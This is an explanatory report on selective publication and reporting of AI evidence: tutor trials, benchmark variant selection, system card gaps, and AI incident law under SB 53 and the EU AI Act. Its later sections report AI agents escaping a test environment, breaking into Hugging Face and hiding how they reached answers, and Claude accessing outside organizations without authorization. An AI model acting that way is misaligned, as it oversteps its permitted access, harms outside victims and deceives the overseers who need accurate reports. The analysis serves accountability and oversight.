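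*AI in Science*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (Codreanu et al.), surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Over a five-day week, that is about 80 minutes a day, three times what British officials reported for Copilot. Scientists may well gain more, and AI tools improved a great deal between the two surveys, but this estimate also depends on people imagining their work without AI.

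The same survey gives a reason not to equate hours saved with research done. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. If a regulator estimated the research lost to a three-month delay in a new model by multiplying seven hours by the number of working scientists, the estimate would be too high, because some of those hours would have gone into hypotheses that are still waiting to be tested.

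### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomized trials avoid many of these problems because researchers assign the tool at random and can measure the result with a test. But whoever runs the trial still chooses the setting and the comparison, and the people who publicize it choose which result to put first.

For Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers from Google and Fab AI randomized 48 math classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students. Half the classes used Google's Gemini tutor in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who were already strong at math gained the most.

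Google took real precautions. It pre-registered the trial, publicly recording its measures and planned analysis before the results were known. It also hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the tests and to score them without knowing which classes had used the tutor.

The comparison classes carried on with ordinary lessons. The tutor classes got tablets or computers as well as the tutor, and worked in pairs through lessons with a set structure. All the teachers had the same training, but the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the devices, the pair work and the lesson structure. Google acknowledges this and calls the teachers' role essential. An eight-week trial also can't show whether the gains last, or how much of them came from the novelty of the devices.

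The trial's results were described more strongly to the public than in the technical report. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* presents the trial as one of two studies showing the "positive profound effect" that AI can have. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* puts the gain at 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The technical report gives the same figure but also states the benchmark, which is typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The same gain would equal fewer years in a school system where students learn faster. On the report's scale, the confidence interval runs from about two months of progress to about three years.

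Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied a different tutor for much longer. Over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly assigned grade levels to use Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The students were behind in math and already attended daily remedial sessions. The funders included charitable foundations and Canadian research councils. Khan Academy supplied data but didn't design or run the study. Most of the comparison schools used other math software, so the study mostly compared Khan Academy with competing products rather than with ordinary lessons.

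Assignment to the program raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. The first year alone showed no reliable effect, so a shorter trial might have found no benefit. The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without any AI, and the median student messaged the AI tutor on only a third of the days they practiced and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

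In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, reports and explains both 0.06 and 0.08 but chooses to "anchor on" a third figure, 0.14, which is the implied effect of taking part for the whole second year. Roughly two in five students left the remedial program during the study, and the lower figures include them. A parent whose child will attend all year might reasonably want the 0.14, but a school district deciding whether to buy the program needs something closer to 0.06 or 0.08, because some of its students will leave too. Readers who remember only one number from the article will remember 0.14, even though Khan is open about the lower figures and also says that students rarely used the AI tutor.

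The third trial, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), studied the courses of 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with sections of the same course without access.

The developer's own trial had the best result of the three, but three such different trials cannot show a sponsor effect. They differ in country, age group, product, length, measure and comparison, and any of these could explain the gap. Medical researchers can study sponsor effects because they have many trials of similar drugs to compare, but there is no such body of trials yet for AI tutors.

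How students use an AI tutor can affect a study's result more than who pays for the study. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. Students who used an AI assistant with a structured method for prompting it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides. Students who used the assistant without the method scored only 0.09 higher. A developer that wanted a good result could teach its participants to use the product well, which many customers will never learn to do.

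A company may also test a different product from the one it later sells. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports an earlier British trial in which expert human tutors supervised the AI and could revise its messages before the 165 students saw them. The result is good evidence for supervised AI tutoring, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that a child uses alone.

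People outside companies can also have a stake in the results, because those who have spent months building something usually want it to work, whether or not they stand to make money from it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested a platform whose development was led by one of the paper's joint first authors, and two of the researchers who led the platform and training work also helped design the study.

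### Trials that never come out

Selective publication can inflate a reported benefit even if every trial is sound. The Sierra Leone trial's confidence interval implies that chance alone would often move its result by 0.1 standard deviations or more. Suppose a tutor's true effect is 0.1, and a company runs many trials of the same size but publishes only those with a statistically significant benefit. Only about 13% would qualify, because a trial would need an estimate of about 0.23. Every published estimate would be more than double the true effect, and the average would be 0.29.

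There is no sign that Google did this. Google describes the Sierra Leone report as the first from a series of trials in several countries, and has promised a short report on each trial as it progresses. Because the series is pre-registered, outsiders can compare the registered trials with the published reports and ask about any that are missing. An internal survey or product test usually leaves no public trace unless the company mentions it.

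### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, makes a stronger kind of claim. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, it found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo publishes the mileage, so crashes can be measured per mile, and it states the human benchmark it uses. A federal order also requires it to report crashes, so leaving out the bad ones would break the law. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone guessing how a trip would have gone with a human driver.

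Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 expected from human drivers, so the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear. The benchmark's most obvious weakness is that people don't report every crash. American road-safety officials estimate that police never learn of about a third of injury crashes, so an analyst who builds a benchmark from police records has to raise it and must judge by how much. If Waymo's benchmark includes the full correction and no correction was needed, its cars had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, rather than 82% fewer.

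Outsiders can check the crash counts against the reports that federal regulators publish. Insurance claims are another check, because injured people file them, not Waymo. A 2024 study compared claims over 25 million driverless Waymo miles with those for human drivers, and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. That agrees with the crash data, although Waymo's own researchers did the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

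Waymo still supplies the mileage from its own logs, chooses which cities and roads to serve and when to suspend service, and decides what counts as a comparable human benchmark. A benchmark can only partly adjust for the choices about where and when to drive. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars, so it is a fair benchmark for the effect on public safety but an easy one for the quality of the driving. An injury count also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. If a car drives into a closed construction zone and hits nothing, the trip adds to the mileage but not to the crashes.

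Deaths are still too rare for a good comparison between Waymo and human drivers. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles. With so few expected, one crash more or less would change the result a lot.

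## How safety and capability tests are selected for publication

A score on a safety or capability test exists only because a developer decided to run the test, whereas Waymo's crashes happen whether or not the company wants to count them. The score then reaches a system card only after several more decisions. Most scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. The questions in a benchmark are fixed, but the developer has a lot of freedom in how to ask them.

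### From the run to the system card

The developer first chooses which benchmarks to use. *Evaluation Cards*, a project that tracks published results, covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, or about 18 results per model on average. Many results are missing because the benchmark doesn't apply to the model, such as an image benchmark for a model that only handles text. But a developer can also pick benchmarks that make its model look good. Medical researchers call this outcome switching if the choice is made after seeing the scores.

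The most informative safety tests may be internal ones rather than public benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they relied on internal tests for important decisions, using staged attacks, logs of real use and user feedback. One worried that published benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety.

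The developer also chooses which version of the model to test. In spring 2025, Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, and released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's operator wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the released version to the leaderboard.

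Developers also choose the prompt, the tools and the amount of effort a model uses in a test. Reiter (2025) describes how an outsider, Alejandro Cuadron, ran a coding benchmark on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the setup were perhaps justifiable but made comparisons with other companies' models meaningless. The problem remains with newer models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 lists "high" and "max" versions of Claude Opus 5.5 separately, so a single product name can have several scores. *EvalCards* (2025) looks at several model releases and finds that setup details are often missing or inconsistent.

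A reported score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in ten tries 97% of the time. A developer could honestly report either figure if it stated which one it was.

Finally, the developer decides whether and when to publish the result. A bad result published a month after the model's release can't affect the decisions of people who adopted it on the first day.

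These choices multiply. With three versions of a model, three prompts and three effort settings, a developer has 27 scores on the same benchmark.

### How much the best score exaggerates

Suppose a developer tests n variants of a model that are all equally good. Their scores vary only by chance, following a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes only the highest, then

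expected published score = μ + σ × e(n)

where e(n) is the average maximum of n independent draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tested (n) | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A single variant has about a 2% chance of scoring two standard deviations or more above its true quality. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does is 46%. Most of the exaggeration comes from the first ten variants, so a developer can get a misleading score even without a very large testing program.

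Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best score partly helps find a better model. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ, the best score exceeds the average by e(n) × √(τ² + σ²), and only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that excess is real. When τ and σ are both 10 points, the best of 27 variants appears to be 28 points better than average but is only 14 points better. A fresh test of the chosen variant would remove the other 14 points.

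### The Leaderboard Illusion

On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected contests from the live site between January and March 2025 to look for models that companies were testing under false names.

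"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, the small company Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. Companies could see how each variant scored and publish only the best score.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. Instead, they entered two identical copies of a model under different names, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to the operator about how often those models appeared.

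The operator, now called Arena, disputed much of the paper. It replied that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release. It also objected that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error.

Arena was right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. Each copy's score had a margin of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that kept only the higher score would still have gained four places from this noise.

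The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect, mostly because they assumed different spreads of scores. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and elsewhere about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula above, these imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points. Arena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. The margins of error in the researchers' experiment suggest that chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 21 points, enough to win 53% of votes against an equally good model. With more votes per variant, the gain would be smaller.

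Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. Both points are fair, but new votes correct only for luck. If a company picks a variant that scored highest because it flatters voters, it will keep its high score however many people vote.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score based on votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that offers a model on the site shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also shows the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold.

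Companies can still test several variants privately, withdraw them partway through and withhold the results. The first recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. Without those scores, readers don't know how many variants a company tested and can't correct for the selection.

### When a low score is the good news

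In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, the developer benefits from a low score. It can get one by putting little effort into the test, without having to run many tests and hide the high scores.

If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, a developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 5%, but a criminal who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can also lower the score by giving the model poor tools or little time, or by testing a version that refuses to attempt the task. A low score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, while the best of many capability scores is closer to an upper bound on what a typical customer will get.

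Selection bias needn't be deliberate, because engineers have less reason to improve the prompt after a low score on a hacking test than after a low score on a coding test.

A reader can look for uneven testing by comparing different parts of the same system card. If the model had ten attempts and the best available tools in the coding tests, but one attempt and few tools in the hacking tests, the low hacking score is weak evidence of safety. This works only if the card describes both setups. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 75% had some safety information, but it often consisted of general warnings that didn't explain how the model had been tested. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412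 claims from model cards and evaluation reports and found good support for 38% of all claims but only 26% of those about safety.

### What system cards leave out

System cards from the leading developers have become much longer. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had 6 pages of assessment in June 2024, while the card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 pages in April 2026. But a longer card can still be selective. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that the card for those two later models overstates how verifiable its claims are and understates how serious some declines in safety were. Simula found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google.

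The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their main model, but only four published risk evaluations: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Two companies released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score is due to memorization. Wan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to incentives, since capability scores help sell a product while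 risk results could help someone sue the company.

The question about risk evaluations requires developers to publish them at release. That may be why Google is not among the four, even though its system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed a worrying result on cyberattacks.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but growing secrecy may not explain the whole drop. The researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and companies that take part tend to score higher.

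The gaps in disclosure are even wider for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index in which only four of the 13 most autonomous agents disclosed any safety evaluations.

### Social impacts, by category

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at less dramatic harms. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven subjects, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

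Developers' reporting scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' scored 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so they would not have found studies that ignored it, but they gave a developer's report a 0 for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

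The changes over time within developers' own reports avoid the first problem. The table combines the paper's quarterly averages for reports published at release.

| Subject | Models released through 2023 (65) | 2024 (74) | January–September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
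| Environmental costs | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Some of the decline could come from new developers entering the sample, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

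They also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One said that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay". Sensitive content got more attention, partly because a model that produces hate speech embarrasses the company directly. Outside studies can test a model for bias, but they can't supply missing figures on its electricity use or the pay of the people who labeled its data, because only the developer and its suppliers have them.

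### Security, cost or concealment

Developers have legitimate reasons to omit some results. Publishing the exact questions in a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. Good tests can be expensive, and a developer may lack the data it needs. For example, it can't estimate emissions if the owner of a data center won't disclose the center's location. Some tests are also bad, and a developer should stop using a benchmark if it finds that the answer key is full of errors.

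Readers can ask whether a developer's reason for withholding information covers everything it left out. Security might justify withholding a test's questions, but it rarely justifies hiding that the test took place or how many attempts the model had. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google have cited security for withholding other information, yet both disclose how they protect their models from theft, which sounds at least as sensitive.

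A company's past reporting can also help show whether it is leaving out results selectively. Privacy and labor conditions have always been hard to measure, so sparse reporting on them may have an innocent explanation. But companies used to report environmental impacts and then largely stopped, even though measuring them was still possible. Expense is a similarly weak explanation when a company stops publishing a result that smaller competitors still publish.

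The most direct way to check for selective reporting is to see whether the missing results are worse than the published ones. Suppose a developer reported 20 benchmarks for its last model and dropped 6 of them for its new one. Outsiders run all 20 and find that the new model does worse than the old one on 4, all of which the developer dropped. If the developer had chosen the 6 without regard to the results, the chance that they would include all 4 would be about 3 in 1,000.

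If outsiders run a benchmark that a developer left out and the model scores badly, that doesn't prove concealment, because a fault in the benchmark could both cause the bad score and justify dropping the benchmark. Pre-registration would help by showing whether the developer found the fault before or after seeing the score. Outsiders also can't run secret tests or test models they can't use, so this check works worst for the most dangerous capabilities.

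## How a harm becomes, or fails to become, a reported incident

Before a regulator hears about a harm, someone has to notice it, work out that an AI system was involved and write it down. The event then has to fit the legal definition of an incident, the company has to report it, and the report has to end up in a record that officials use. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm gets through all six stages, and it can be very low even if most harms get through each one.

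### Where harms drop out

Some harms are harder to detect than a driverless car hitting a wall. A patient who takes too little of a medicine on a chatbot's advice, for example, may simply stay ill for longer. Developers can search their logs, but the logs can be enormous. At a California legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, transcribed by CalMatters, an OpenAI witness said that, following a single incident, outside experts were helping the company go through billions of actions by AI agents.

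Victims may also notice a harm without knowing that AI played a part. A representative of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the same hearing that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came from a frontier model. In one night in late July, intruders broke into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota. An Anthropic witness said there was no known use of AI, which leaves open the possibility that it was used undetected. The witness also said that attackers now split their work into small steps and give some of them to less capable open models. A developer that checks its own logs may see only harmless-looking fragments.

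Someone also has to record the event as a harm. A support worker may mark an angry message as resolved, and an engineer may log a model's misbehavior as an outage. Each is recording the part of the problem they have to fix, and is not necessarily hiding anything.

Next, somebody at the company, probably a lawyer, compares the event with the legal definition and decides whether to report it. If they decide not to, the state may never learn that the company considered reporting it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer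 Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Finally, the report has to reach the people who make decisions. Most California legislators will see only anonymized totals once a year, which may be too late and too vague to affect a vote.

If 80% of harms get through each stage, 26% get through all six. At 50% per stage, fewer than 2% do. The table follows 10,000 harms of each of three kinds. The percentages are invented for illustration, and the legal definition used here covers serious harm to people or property.

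| Stage | Injury crash in a driverless taxi | Break-in by an AI agent | Harmful medical advice from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | 98% (9,800 left) | 60% (6,000 left) | 30% (3,000 left) |
| Someone traces it to AI | 98% (9,604) | 50% (3,000) | 30% (900) |
| The company records it | 98% (9,412) | 90% (2,700) | 20% (180) |
| It fits the legal definition | 95% (8,941) | 20% (540) | 10% (18) |
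| The company reports it | 95% (8,494) | 80% (432) | 80% (14) |
| The report enters the record officials use | 90% (7,645) | 90% (389) | 90% (13) |

An official who counted these reports would think that injury crashes were almost 600 times as common as harmful medical advice, although the two are equally common. Harms are most likely to go unreported when they are private, develop slowly and have several possible causes.

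A reform achieves little if it targets a stage where few cases are lost. If a heavier fine made companies report every case of harmful medical advice that fit the definition, the final count would rise only from 13 to 16. If companies instead recorded 40% of the cases traced to their models, up from 20%, it would rise to 26.

Multiplying the average chances of passing each stage can also overstate how many harms go unreported, because some harms are likely to pass every stage. Suppose half of all harms are severe and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other half are mild and have a 10% chance. The average chance is 50%, which suggests that 1.6% of harms get through all six stages, but the true share is 27%. The record would include about half of the severe harms and almost none of the mild ones, so it would be a fair guide only to severe harms.

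### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide how they had got their answers. OpenAI later published a detailed chronology, so outsiders can see where information about the incident was held up.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around May 26 that an agent had internet access it shouldn't have had. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an internal system failed, responders found evidence of a serious compromise. OpenAI took the system offline, told the software's maker about the flaw and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The significance of the agents' activity still wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for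 incident response.

OpenAI's staff had therefore detected the warning signs, but they recorded only some of them, and did so as a security alert and an outage rather than as parts of one problem. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the outside researchers OpenAI brought in agreed not to examine how well it had responded, so most of the evidence about these signs comes from OpenAI itself.

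The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know whose. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to look at its own agents. It told Hugging Face on July 20 that they were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

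OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly once it knew. But the victim had detected the breach first, and without the alert on July 19 it might have been recorded as an attack by an unknown hacker. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### Why the breach "did not meet the threshold"

At the August hearing, a legislator asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether the state's portal had received any reports. He didn't answer that question, but said that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He had already told the legislators that the information about these incidents came from voluntary public disclosure, not legally required reports.

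The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if this leads to death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
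- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior

The breach caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so it could fall only under the clause on deception, the one clause that doesn't require harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude from the clause's wording that the breach arguably falls outside it.

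They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on August 26 that the agents had. A lawyer could still dispute whether hiding things from a test's scoring system counts as subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring".

SB 53's exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI. It covers only deception that a test was designed to elicit, and this test was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation, which implies a broader exception than the one in the text.

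The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that the breach did limited damage, and that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the potential consequences of its actions. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach involved both, though on a far smaller scale than the statute describes. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the statute's wording doesn't require it.

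A company also has to decide whether an event shows deception and increased risk before anyone has investigated it thoroughly. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI's 15 days to report it would have ended on August 4, about three weeks before the independent findings on deception came out. Arnold and Llerena object that this requires a company to already have the information that a report is meant to produce.

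Whether SB 53 requires a report also depends on which model was involved. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier but doesn't require it. Anthropic's witness said that one of the company's incidents involved such a model.

### What OpenAI told the EU

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

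The Act may not require companies to report incidents that involve only unreleased models. Its duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the breach, but it has released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI might have argued that it did not have to report the breach.

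The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this kind of testing. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

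### How the definitions differ

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's and Illinois's laws both use California's definition of a critical safety incident. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* described an earlier, broader New York bill that would have required companies to report potential risks of serious harm before any incident happened.

In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duty, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

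| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm or near miss | Harm, except for certain deception by a model | Same as California | Harm | Harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Severity | Any death or bodily injury after loss of control or access to weights; otherwise more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as California | One death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | Same as the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
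| Internal use and testing | Covered, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Same as California | Disputed for models not yet on the market | Covers the model's whole lifecycle |
| Causation | The event must cause the injury, or the model must "materially contribute" to a catastrophe | Same as California | "Directly or indirectly" leads to the harm | Same as the Act, including reasonable suspicion of a link |
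| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

If a chatbot's advice contributed to one person's suicide, the EU's definition might cover it, because it includes harm caused indirectly and applies even to a single death. California's definition almost certainly wouldn't, unless the developer had also lost control of the model.

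California's SB 53 wouldn't require a developer to report the theft of even the most capable model's weights if nobody was hurt, but the EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days. SB 53 also has a broader definition of "critical safety incident", which helps determine which employees qualify for whistleblower protection. That definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, includes unauthorized access to a model's weights that damages only property.

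Broad definitions can be hard to apply. Many of the AI Act's terms are vague or undefined, which industry has criticized (DLA Piper, 2025). The Commission's draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not the separate reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). Those developers have an official reporting template, but they must still judge for themselves whether a harm was indirect or a disruption serious.

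Even a short reporting deadline can allow long delays. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has more time after an incident to report it.

### A simpler rule for cars

Road-safety regulators avoid some of these arguments by not asking companies to decide whether a system caused a crash. Since 2021, a *Standing General Order* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. A company has to report a crash if it was serious enough and the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if another driver was at fault.

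NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Minor crashes of driverless vehicles must be reported only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. For driver-assistance systems, which leave a human responsible for the driving, companies no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing.

The changes save companies from filing reports about scratched bumpers, but they make it harder to compare crash counts before and after June 2025. If a quarter of a company's reported crashes had involved less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries, its count would fall by 25% even if its driving did not improve.

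Even this order depends on companies finding out about crashes, and NHTSA warns that companies differ in how much data they collect. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it data after a collision will learn of crashes that another manufacturer hears about only if the owner complains. The first manufacturer's cars may then look more dangerous only because it learns of more of their crashes.

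### Late and missing reports

Anthropic found some of its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Its witness told the August hearing that, after OpenAI's announcement, the company searched about 140,000 logs of similar tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. In those cases, an evaluation partner had mistakenly left internet access open.

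We also know how many logs were searched, which is rare for such incidents and lets us estimate a rate. If each log covers one test run, Claude broke into an outside organization about once in every 47,000 runs. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of that to almost three times as high.

Anthropic reported further cases on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), saying that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

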